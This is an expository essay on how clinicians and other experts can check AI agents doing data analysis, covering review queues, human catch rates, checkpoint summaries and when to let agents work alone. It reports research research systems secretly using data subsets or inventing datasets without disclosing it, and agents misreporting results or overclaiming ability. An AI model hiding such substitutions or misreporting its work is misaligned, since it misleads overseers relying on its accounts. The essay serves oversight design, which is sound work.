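She could check a random sample. Checking 200 labels takes 100 minutes and would catch about 20 of the 2,000 errors, or 1%. But it lets her estimate the error rate at roughly 6–15%, which she can't do from cases chosen because they looked suspicious. The sample will usually miss rare faults. If a fault affects 20 of the 20,000 stays, there is an 82% chance that the sample includes none of them.

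She could run the labelling several times and check only the cases where the answers differ. This finds more errors per hour but misses every error that the runs share. If each run reads a missing smoking history as "non-smoker", the runs will agree about all the patients who arrived unconscious. Using different models helps less than one might expect. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, cites a panel of nine model judges from seven families whose votes, after allowing for shared errors, were worth about two independent votes.

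Or she could start with the errors that are expected to produce the most wrong values. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one patient's label is wrong, and a 5% chance that the agent has misread the unit of 6,000 creatinine readings. The expected number of wrong values is 0.2 for the label and 300 for the unit, so she should settle the unit first. However, someone has to estimate these chances, so a question nobody thinks of, such as whether route 9 has a special meaning, never gets onto the list.

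### A queue built from disagreements

In *EviSearch*, Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measured how much a list of disagreements can achieve. Their system reads published trials of treatments for one kind of advanced prostate cancer and fills in a table with 133 columns, such as the number of patients and the side effects. Two agents extract every value separately, one from the whole paper, including images of its pages, and the other from only the text of pages it finds by searching. A third agent extracts the values itself, then sees the other two agents' answers and chooses a final one. The same language model, used as a verifier, rereads the page cited for each value.

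A value joins the review queue if the first two agents disagree or the verifier can't reproduce it. The queue contains 15.6% of the table's cells, or about 21 of the 133 for each paper. Accuracy is 91.70% without any review and would be 95.22% if a reviewer corrected every error in the queue. The queue must therefore hold this share of the errors:

(95.22 − 91.70) / (100 − 91.70) = 3.52 / 8.30 ≈ 42%

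Ahuja and colleagues put it at 40% and report that 27% of the queued cells are wrong. The small difference probably arises because the accuracy score gives partial credit, while the 40% seems to be a count of cells.

They also calculated what would happen if the reviewer went on to the cells that both agents had left empty. She would then review 63.4% of the table and bring accuracy to 98.04%. These figures show where all the errors are, with partly wrong values counting as part of an error:

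| Cells | Share of the table | Share of the errors | Errors per 100 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the queue | 15.6% | 42% | 23 |
| Left empty by both agents | 47.8% | 34% | 6 |
| All others | 36.6% | 24% | 5 |

The queue is a good place to start, since errors are about four times as common there as elsewhere. But more than half of the errors lie outside it, in cells where the two agents agreed. This is expected, because all the agents run on one model, Qwen3.6-27B, and differ mainly in how they read the paper. The verifier, which runs on the same model, reproduced 98.9% of the values in the table, so it can have caught only a small part of the errors.

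The system should also ask a person about values the verifier can't confirm, rather than let the verifier delete them. Ahuja and colleagues tried deleting them, and 53% of the removed values were correct.

A reviewer who checks only the queued cells will never see the errors the agents share, so she should also check a random sample of the other cells. At five or six errors per 100 cells, a sample of 100 would almost certainly reveal that shared errors exist, but it would find few of them.

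### If the reviewer misses some errors

No clinician worked through this queue. The 95.22% is a calculation, and Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes a reviewer who corrects every error she inspects. If she catches 70% of them, accuracy is

91.70 + 0.70 × 3.52 = 94.16%

The expert may also make correct values wrong. For every 1,000 cells in the table, the queue contains 156, of which about 114 are correct. If she wrongly changes 5% of the correct ones, she adds about six errors, and accuracy falls to 93.6%.

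Whether the review queue is worth having depends on how reliably the reviewer catches errors. Without review, the agent that searches the text scored 92.27%, higher than the full system. With a perfect reviewer, checking a random 15.6% of that agent's cells raises its score to 93.47%, still 1.75 points below the full system with its queue. This lead shrinks as the reviewer gets worse, because the full system starts from a lower score. If the reviewer catches only a quarter of the errors she sees, the two approaches score about the same, and below that the text-searching agent scores higher.

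Finding only a quarter of the errors would be a poor result, but reviewers can do nearly that badly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also cites an experiment in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a scientific paper, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

### How many errors people catch

Three experiments measured how well people check work done by AI. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a task much like the one in *EviSearch*. They asked 162 members of the public to check facts extracted from three science articles, and deliberately made 30% of the answers wrong, close to the 27% in the *EviSearch* queue. One group saw the full article, another saw three passages picked by a search program, and the third saw an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer.

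The share of wrong answers that each group caught follows from two published averages, the share of answers people judged correctly (accuracy) and the share they accepted as correct (acceptance). With 30% of answers wrong, it is

0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

For the group with explanations, this gives 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6, or about 0.41.

The experiment in *WaitGPT* (2024) used tasks closer to data-pipeline work. Twelve postgraduates judged a model's analysis code for ten tasks, and the code for six of them contained an error. For some tasks, they saw the code with comments. For the others, they saw a diagram of the steps with a small picture of the table growing or shrinking, and they could open the code and the data.

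In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a technology company check answers from a web-search agent. The participants saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short account with citations, or a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Experiment | What people saw | Faulty results caught | Correct results accepted |
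|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 74% | 91% |
| | Three passages | 81% | 84% |
| | Model's explanation | 41% | 98% |
| *WaitGPT* | Code | 58% | 96% |
| | Diagram | 67% | 100% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| | Citations | 52% | 83% |
| | Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

People were good at accepting correct work but much worse at spotting faulty work, so the 70% in the calculation above is near the top of the range. Even if reviewers made no correct values wrong, reviewing the *EviSearch* queue at the catch rates from Irons and colleagues would bring accuracy to about 94.5% with passages and 93.1% with explanations.

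### Why people trust wrong results

People needed 25 seconds per answer with an explanation and 46 with the full article, and they felt equally sure of their judgements. Their overall accuracy was 81% with explanations and 86% with the article. The gap was small because most of the answers were correct, and people with explanations accepted nearly all of those. However, they also accepted 59% of the wrong answers. This is over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output more often than its quality justifies.

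The explanations that Irons and colleagues tested were one-sided, so explanations that gave the case for and against an answer might do less harm. Showing passages from the article was a good compromise for simple facts, such as where a study took place. For answers that drew on several parts of the article, people seemed to do best with the full text, though its advantage over passages could be due to chance.

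The *EviSearch* review screen shows both kinds of help. The reviewer sees the source page with the value highlighted, the competing answers, the third agent's verdict on each, and the verifier's reading. Hiding the verdicts until the reviewer has answered would be safer. At 46 seconds each, the 21 queued values from one paper would take a manageable 16 minutes, compared with an hour and 42 minutes for all 133, although a trial report is harder to read than a science article for the public.

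A sensible-looking method can mislead people as much as an explanation can. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. Participants caught the smallest share of errors with the flowchart, the format that drew the most attention to the steps. That ranking is tentative because each format was tested on different tasks and each percentage is based on only about 23 judgements. In a further study of twelve people, an interface built around requirements and assumptions helped participants find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

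The same researchers had earlier watched people use the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. For six users, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of them noticed. An agent that fills in a missing lactate value with the median does much the same thing, and a clinician who sees only the finished model is even less likely to notice.

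The diagrams in *WaitGPT* helped most when the mistake was visible in the data. In one task the code had sorted numbers as text, which puts 1000 before 90. Five of six people caught this with the diagram, compared with two of six who saw only the code. But in a task about the highest-paid current employees, the code had failed to remove people on leave, and the diagram group did slightly worse, with four of six correct against five of six. A diagram shows the steps the code takes, so a missing step is easy to overlook. With so few people, either difference could be due to chance. Ten of the twelve participants reported more confidence in the results with the diagram, so their confidence improved more than their judgements did.

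### Knowing the field and knowing the code

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, observed how 22 people with different backgrounds, all from a large software company, checked an AI assistant's analyses. The participants made 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses with real errors by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. The study does not report how often they caught the errors. In 41 of the checks, they began by following the assistant's method, and many turned to the data only after something looked wrong.

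Software engineers tended to read the code. Participants who knew no Python could often follow it by translating the steps into SQL, a database language they knew. Others used general knowledge to find errors. One saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films, and another thought 2,800 flights into one city in a day was a lot. Reading the method carefully did not always prevent mistakes. Two people reached wrong conclusions because they relied on the assistant's account of what it had done.

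Participants often noticed errors sooner when the assistant stated its assumptions. In one analysis, it wrote that it assumed the column "2021" held a hotel's rank in that year, but the column was only a yes/no marker. Someone who knows the data can correct that assumption without reading any code. A prototype in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* makes such corrections easier by pairing the code for each step with assumptions that the user can edit.

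Knowing the field doesn't help a reviewer interpret an unfamiliar statistic. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) describes a human reviewer who passed nine faulty results from two business-analysis agents. In four of them, an agent had called its delivery forecasts well calibrated although they were consistently biased. The reviewer didn't know how to read the measure that showed this bias and accepted the agent's interpretation. The other five were errors in database queries. A language model given written criteria for the field and access to the agent's steps automatically flagged all nine.

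Automatic reviewers have the opposite weakness. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that agents reviewing 72 student research projects reliably caught problems in the code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. A hospital should therefore have a program or a data scientist check the joins, the split and the metric, and keep the clinician's time for checking what the columns mean and whether the patients in the data look right.

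No one in these experiments was a clinician checking data from her own ward. Such a clinician might catch more errors because she knows the patients and cares about the result, or she might trust the agent on everything outside her specialty. Irons and colleagues say their findings still need testing with domain experts. A hospital can measure a clinician's catch rate by hiding known errors in her review queue and counting how many she finds. Ten errors are too few, because finding seven of them is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, but the hospital can combine results from several sessions.

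### Subsets and invented data

A reviewer can't question a decision nobody tells her about. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up as a paper. The systems had to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. The researchers had reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a legitimate method could hardly score above 80% or 70%, respectively.

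Each system made 20 attempts. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% three times and 97.48% once. The researchers found that in those four runs, and in a fifth that scored 80.3%, it had used only part of the supplied data or had generated its own, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. In one, it tested its method on a subset and scored 71.0%, just over the limit of 70%. In the other, it made up a dataset, which it justified in its logs as a way to work faster, and scored 66.0%. It did not mention the change in either paper.

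A perfect score on this task is an obvious warning, but 66.0% and 80.3% look ordinary, and outside an experiment nobody knows the highest score that can be reached honestly. Counting rows is a more dependable check. If the hospital supplied 20,000 stays and the model's results describe 2,000, the other 18,000 are unaccounted for. To detect invented data, the software also needs to record which files the agent opened and which it created.

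In the researchers' auditing experiment, the language model that checked projects for leakage also checked for poorly chosen test datasets, misused metrics and selective reporting. For each fault, half of the projects it checked had that fault, in some cases because the researchers had planted it. Across all four faults, the model was right 51.4% of the time when given only the final paper, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when also given the logs and code.

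The extra material helped a great deal, but the auditor still raised many false alarms. It caught 78% of the faulty projects but flagged 30% of the sound ones. If only 10 of 100 projects had a fault, it would flag about 8 of those and 27 of the others, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. The experiment doesn't show how well people would do with the same logs. A clinician is unlikely to read them, so somebody has to summarize them.

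### What to hand over at each checkpoint

The useful checkpoints are the points where a mistake would spread into later work: after the agent has settled the rows and outcome, cleaned the values, assigned the labels, chosen the columns and trained the model. At each one, the clinician should receive a single page. For the invented hospital, the page after cleaning might contain this:

| Item | What the page shows | What the clinician can judge |
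|---|---|---|
| Row counts before and after | 20,000 stays before, 18,900 after. The agent removed 1,100 stays that ended within 24 hours, 160 of them in death. | Do that many patients leave or die on the first day? |
| Changed values | 1,950 creatinine readings from March onwards, multiplied by 88.4, so that 1.0 became 88. Below are the five largest changes and five random ones. | Did the laboratory change its units in March? |
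| Excluded columns | ICU days, because staff fill it in at discharge. Lactate, because half the values are missing. | Is either column useful after all? |
| Substitutions | The plan was to use all 18,900 stays. The agent used a random 5,000 to save time. It generated no data. | Does the sample include enough dialysis patients? |
| Unresolved questions | 1,240 stays have route code 9. Does it mean "unknown"? The agent has left the code as it is. | What does the code mean? |

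The agent's reason for the second exclusion is true, but she would probably still object to dropping the lactate column, because a blank value often means that no doctor was worried. If the page had listed only the columns the agent kept, she would have had nothing to object to.

Ordinary software should fill in the facts on this page, because an agent that leaves a substitution out of its paper may also leave it out of a summary. Software can count rows, compare columns and copy old and new values from the log that a reversible script keeps. RADAR, the system that Yan and colleagues built to catch silent errors, already records the inputs the agent declares for each operation, along with the operation's settings and result. The agent has to write the reasons and questions, but the clinician should see the evidence and form her own opinion before she sees the agent's.

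She also needs a way to act on what she reads. In *AdaLens* (2026), a system for supervising long analyses, the user can select a data column and tell the agent to ignore it, or pause one line of work while the others continue. On the hospital's page, a button beside "lactate" would let her restore the column without describing the problem in a chat.

If the expert may run out of time, the unresolved questions should come first on the page, starting with the one that affects the most patients. All five headings should appear every time, with "none" written under any that don't apply. Otherwise she can't tell whether the agent made no substitutions or the software failed to record them.

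## Deciding whether the agent may work without an expert

Reading even one page at each checkpoint takes a clinician time, and the agent may have to wait for her answer. Few businesses would accept that delay for every small forecast. An organisation therefore has to decide which choices the agent can make alone. It can start by comparing agents with people.

### A contest between teams and unaided agents

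*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 prediction challenges from commerce, food production, healthcare, insurance, manufacturing and retail banking. Entrants had to predict, for example, how long food would keep, whether a patient would return to the hospital, and which customers would default on a loan. In October 2025, 80 people in 29 teams competed for ten days. They could use any AI tools and submit up to 100 sets of predictions per challenge. After the contest, the researchers gave the same challenges to AI systems working without human help.

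The challenges use different metrics, so the scores depend on rank. If n teams enter a challenge, the team in place r gets

q = (n + 1 − r) / n

Third place among 15 teams earns 13/15, or 0.87, and a team that doesn't enter gets zero. The overall score averages the challenge scores within each industry and then averages the six industry scores.

| Entrant | How it worked | Overall score | Place among the 29 teams |
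|---|---|---|---|
| Best team | People with AI tools | 0.860 | 1 |
| MorphMind | Agent | 0.510 | 9 |
| Claude Code | Agent | 0.458 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | One script per challenge | 0.415 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One script per challenge | 0.391 | 11 |
| Julius AI | Agent | 0.382 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | One script per challenge | 0.325 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One script per challenge | 0.216 | 14 |
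| GPT-4o | One script per challenge | 0.183 | 14 |
| Median team | People with AI tools | 0.156 | – |

Several systems share a rank because the researchers compared each one with the teams separately. All three agents used Claude Opus 4.7 and could run code, read the output and try again. Luo and colleagues conclude that human expertise remains essential and that people and AI together outperform either alone.

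### What the teams said they added

In some teams, a person worked out why a model was failing, for instance because the test data differed from the training data, and the AI then coded the fix. In the healthcare challenges, several participants compared vital signs with medically normal ranges and added measures of whether a patient was stable or recovering. Other participants added business rules, such as thresholds for credit risk. Several teams found that the elaborate features an AI proposed lowered their validation scores. One team gave up on fully autonomous agents because they needed too much prompt-writing and cost too much to run. It did better once people chose the direction and the AI wrote the code.

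These are the teams' own accounts, and nobody reran the entries without the human contributions to see how far the scores would fall. Much of the contributed knowledge is also general. The normal range for a pulse is in any nursing textbook, so the models probably had it and failed to use it. The data are artificial, built from patterns in published literature, and a document explains the terms of each industry. Because no data come from a real hospital, no challenge can depend on what a ward clerk knows about one hospital's codes. The contest may therefore understate what someone with such local knowledge adds.

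Another reported contribution is doubtful. Some participants chose models with slightly lower validation scores because a gap between validation and test scores suggested overfitting, meaning that a model had learned quirks of its training data. Luo and colleagues count this as human judgement, and it may be. But these participants could see their test scores and make 100 submissions per challenge, so they could partly tune their models to the test data. A hospital can't tune a model to future patients this way because it doesn't have their data yet.

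### Ten days against ten minutes

Teams scored zero on challenges they skipped, which makes the agents look better than they were. A team that won every challenge in one industry and entered no others would get 1/6, or 0.167, which is above the median. Many teams skipped challenges. Judging by the published fractions, about 24 teams entered the hospital readmission challenge, 19 entered bank fraud and 15 entered the shelf life of food. An agent's score on a challenge is the share of entrants it beat, so MorphMind's 0.510 means it beat about half of the teams that attempted a typical challenge. It would have finished ahead of 21 of the 29 teams partly because it attempted all 17 challenges.

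Other features of the design held the agents back. They had ten minutes per challenge, or less than three hours in total, while the teams had ten days. The models that wrote a single script faced even tighter limits. The researchers turned off these models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, recommended standard software for tables, and gave them only the file names of images. The scripts could have processed the images, but the models wrote them without seeing any. The agents did have one advantage in that they ran on models released about six months after the contest.

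The tasks also favoured people. While building the challenges, the researchers checked that standard methods applied to the main table did worse than methods that used the extra images, text and documents, so the generic pipelines' poor results are unsurprising. The results show that such problems can exist, but not how common they are in practice.

The contest also did not test people without AI. Every team was free to use it, so the results provide no evidence that collaboration beats people working without AI. The claim that collaboration beats AI alone is better supported, since the best team was far ahead of every agent, but the teams also had much more time, so the effect of human judgement can't be separated from the effect of time. A fairer test would give an agent ten days and 100 submissions, and randomly assign some teams to work without AI.

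The paper discloses that two of its researchers, Xun Xian and Jie Ding, are affiliated with AIScientists, the company that makes MorphMind. This is a reason to be careful with the claim that MorphMind is better than Claude Code. MorphMind's lead is 0.052, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much an agent's score varies. The affiliation doesn't give the researchers an obvious reason to exaggerate what people can do.

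### The roof in the photograph

An earlier experiment by much the same group shows how to build a task that a generic pipeline will fail. In *Can Agentic AI Match the Performance of Human Data Scientists?*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2025) invented 2,000 home insurance policies and set the task of predicting each home's losses in the following year. The table listed the house's value, age and wall material, the storm risk of the area, and the owner's credit score. It left out the roof's condition (good, fair or bad), which was visible only in an artificial aerial photograph.

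In the formula behind the data, the roof affects losses far more than the value of the house does. A bad roof multiplies the expected number of claims by e^2.4 (about 11) and the average claim by e^2 (about 7.4) compared with a good one, so expected losses are about 81 times as high. Doubling the value of the house raises them by only about 2%. Insurers do care about roofs, but few would find it realistic for a mansion to cost them almost the same as a cottage.

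The score was the normalized Gini coefficient, which measures how well a model ranks houses by loss. Suppose four houses have losses of 80, 20, 0 and 0. In the correct order, the first house accounts for 0.8 of the losses and the first two for all of them, so the running shares are 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.95. A random order would average 0.625. A model that swaps the first two houses gets running shares of 0.2, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.80, and its score is

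(0.80 − 0.625) / (0.95 − 0.625) ≈ 0.54

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. After training on half of the policies, the models had these scores on the other half:

| Information used | Normalized Gini |
|---|---|
| Table only | 0.382 |
| Table, plus photographs sorted by software into three groups | 0.504 |
| Table, plus roof condition as judged by GPT-4o-mini | 0.727 |
| Table, plus numerical features that software extracted from the photographs | 0.772 |
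| Table, plus the true roof condition | 0.831 |
| The formula that generated the data | 0.838 |

The first row, which Luo and colleagues label "Agentic AI", is a random forest, a standard prediction method, that they trained without the photographs. They ran no agent and tested no data scientists, so the experiment can't answer the question in the paper's title, although it does measure what the missing information was worth.

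In the rows in between, someone had already decided to use the photographs, and a small language model judged the roofs well enough to close about three quarters of the gap between using the table alone and knowing the true condition. An underwriter would mainly need to say "look at the roof", and a program could then inspect all 2,000. An agent might also think of this without help. In the later contest, which included an insurance challenge with images, the agents made poor use of the visual information, but they had only ten minutes.

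### The case for letting agents work alone

For many organisations, the alternative to an agent is an average analyst or nobody. An agent that takes ten minutes to do as well as a typical entrant is then a bargain. GPT-5.5 used one script per challenge and finished ahead of 19 of the 29 teams. The work is also getting cheaper. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

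Agents are also improving fast, so any rule based on what they couldn't do last year will soon be out of date. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, including data analysis, and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By the following summer, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

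Agents still fall short on office work that wasn't designed to defeat them. The research group Epoch AI gave agents some of its own tasks and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

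One of the October failures closely resembles the errors in the hospital table. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Like the lactate blanks, these gaps came from how the data were produced, and anyone who knew about the limit could have explained them at once.

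An agent's own confidence is a poor guide to when it needs help. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's gains.

Choosing the highest-ranked model doesn't solve the problem, partly because the rankings disagree. GPT-6.2 Astra came 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) places Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as finance and biology. Epoch's practice is a better guide. It dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that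 step. Epoch risks little by letting an agent make charts, because a bad one is easy to spot and takes a minute to replace.

### What European law requires

For some models, an organisation isn't free to decide whether the agent may work without an expert. The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, and two of its articles are the most relevant to this decision.

Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test such a system. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, must manage how the data are collected, labelled, cleaned and combined. It must also state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, look for harmful biases, and identify gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for their purpose.

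Article 14 covers human oversight of the finished system. The provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, ignore or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The amount of oversight should match the risk, the context and how independently the system works.

Neither Article 10 nor Article 14 forbids an agent to clean the data. Article 14 concerns the model used on the ward, not the agent that built it, so a nurse could have a working stop button even if the model relies on ICU days. Article 10 is more relevant, because an agent can't reliably state what a column measures if only a ward clerk knows, and a provider that lets the agent guess is still responsible.

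These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates for high-risk rules:

| High-risk system | Rules apply from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2 December 2027 | A model that decides who can have a loan |
| Embedded in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | Software in a medical device that an outside body must assess |

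The two retail banking challenges in AgentDS involve predicting credit default and detecting fraud. Under the Act, a real model for credit default would normally count as high-risk, but one that only detects financial fraud would not. The Act's list includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for home insurance, so the roof model would not count as high-risk either. An organisation should treat the law as a minimum, since an unlisted model can still do expensive damage.

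### How much freedom to give the agent

Autonomy makes more sense as a setting for each decision than for a whole project. The same agent can safely choose between two prediction methods and be quite unfit to decide what a blank means. For each decision, somebody who knows the work can go through these steps:

1. Ask how anyone would find out that the decision was wrong, and when. "The score would fall" is not a good enough answer, because leakage raises the score.
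2. Ask what could still be undone by then. A reversible script can restore the data, but not a missed treatment.
3. Estimate the harm up to that date, including harm to people who have no say in the project.
4. Compare this with the cost of asking an expert.

A rough formula helps with the last step. The expected benefit of a review is

p × k × t × c

where p is the chance that the agent makes an error an expert could catch, k is the chance that she does catch it, t is the time it would otherwise go unnoticed, and c is the lasting harm per day or week. The value of k is well below 1, since reviewers of AI work often miss a large share of the errors. The numbers will be guesses, but t and c vary so much between projects that even poor guesses can settle the matter.

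The answers then suggest how far to trust the agent:

| If the decision is wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Someone will notice soon, and it is cheap to undo | The agent, with a log and occasional spot checks |
| Nobody will notice for a long time, but the harm is small | The agent makes a provisional choice and puts a question on the next checkpoint page |
| The harm is large or permanent | The expert, before anyone relies on the result |

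A team can also run a new model alongside the old method for a month. The agent can have more freedom during that month because errors become visible before they do any harm.

### A sales forecast

Suppose a bakery wants an agent to forecast how many loaves it will sell each day. If the agent mishandles public holidays, the shop will have too much bread on the first one, and the manager will see it by closing time. She can go back to the old forecast the next morning. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such an error, a 50% chance that the manager would catch it in a review, one day until somebody notices, and £100 of wasted bread a day. The benefit of a review is

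0.2 × 0.5 × 1 × £100 = £10

If the review takes two hours of the manager's time, at a cost of £50, it isn't worth doing, and the agent can clean the data, choose the model and put the forecast into use alone.

One decision is different. On days when the shop sells out by two o'clock, the till records 60 loaves although customers wanted 80. A model trained on these records predicts 60, the bakery bakes 60, and the shop sells all of them. The forecast looks perfect, and nobody notices the lost sales. If there is a 50% chance that the agent makes this mistake, the manager catches it 90% of the time when asked directly, and the shop loses £40 a day for a year, the benefit is

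0.5 × 0.9 × 365 × £40 = £6,570

Asking the manager "Do you ever sell out?" is enough to prevent it. She needn't check anything else, but the agent shouldn't start until she answers.

### A sepsis model

Now suppose the hospital wants a model that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis. Its errors are hard to see even after the model is in use. Staff may mistake a correct warning for a false alarm if the patient gets antibiotics and recovers, and they may assume that a patient the model missed was simply very ill. The hospital can switch the model off, but that won't undo the harm to patients who have already been treated too late.

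Take the same agent, with the same 20% chance of error and a reviewer who catches half. If a bad model delays treatment for one patient a week and nobody notices for six months, the benefit of a review is

0.2 × 0.5 × 26 × 1 = 2.6 patients

spared a delay, in exchange for perhaps a day of a clinician's time. The agent is no less reliable than it was at the bakery. The hospital needs the expert because an error would last longer and do more harm.

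She doesn't have to supervise everything:

| Decision | Bakery forecast | Sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as the outcome | The manager confirms whether the shop sells out | Clinicians define sepsis and when it begins |
| Cleaning values | The agent, with a log | The agent repairs clear cases and asks about patterns that affect many patients |
| Which columns to allow | The agent | A clinician and someone who knows the hospital's software |
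| Which prediction method to use | The agent | The agent, once people have fixed the columns, the split and the metric |
| Putting the model into use | The agent | Clinicians, after a trial |

The clinician can save time on columns by telling the agent when the sepsis model must make its prediction. In the *LeakBench* tests, the newest language models mostly left out information that arrives after that point once they knew when it was. She would still need to object to a column such as "antibiotics ordered", which is available in time but only shows that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

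For the trial, the hospital can run the model for several months without showing its warnings to anyone on the ward, then compare them with diagnoses that clinicians have checked. This reveals many errors before they can hurt anyone, but the estimates are less precise for small groups of patients. If 100 patients develop sepsis and the model flags 60, its true recall is probably between 50% and 70%. If only ten of the 100 are on dialysis and it flags six of them, its recall for dialysis patients could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. A clinician who suspects that the model will miss sepsis in these patients should ask for a longer trial, or for more of their records, before it goes live.

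The settings should also expire when conditions change. If the laboratory buys a new analyser, or the hospital switches to a newer language model, the agent may start making errors that the trial never tested. The bakery's manager will see the surplus bread, but the hospital should withdraw the agent's permission to repair laboratory values until someone has checked the new readings.
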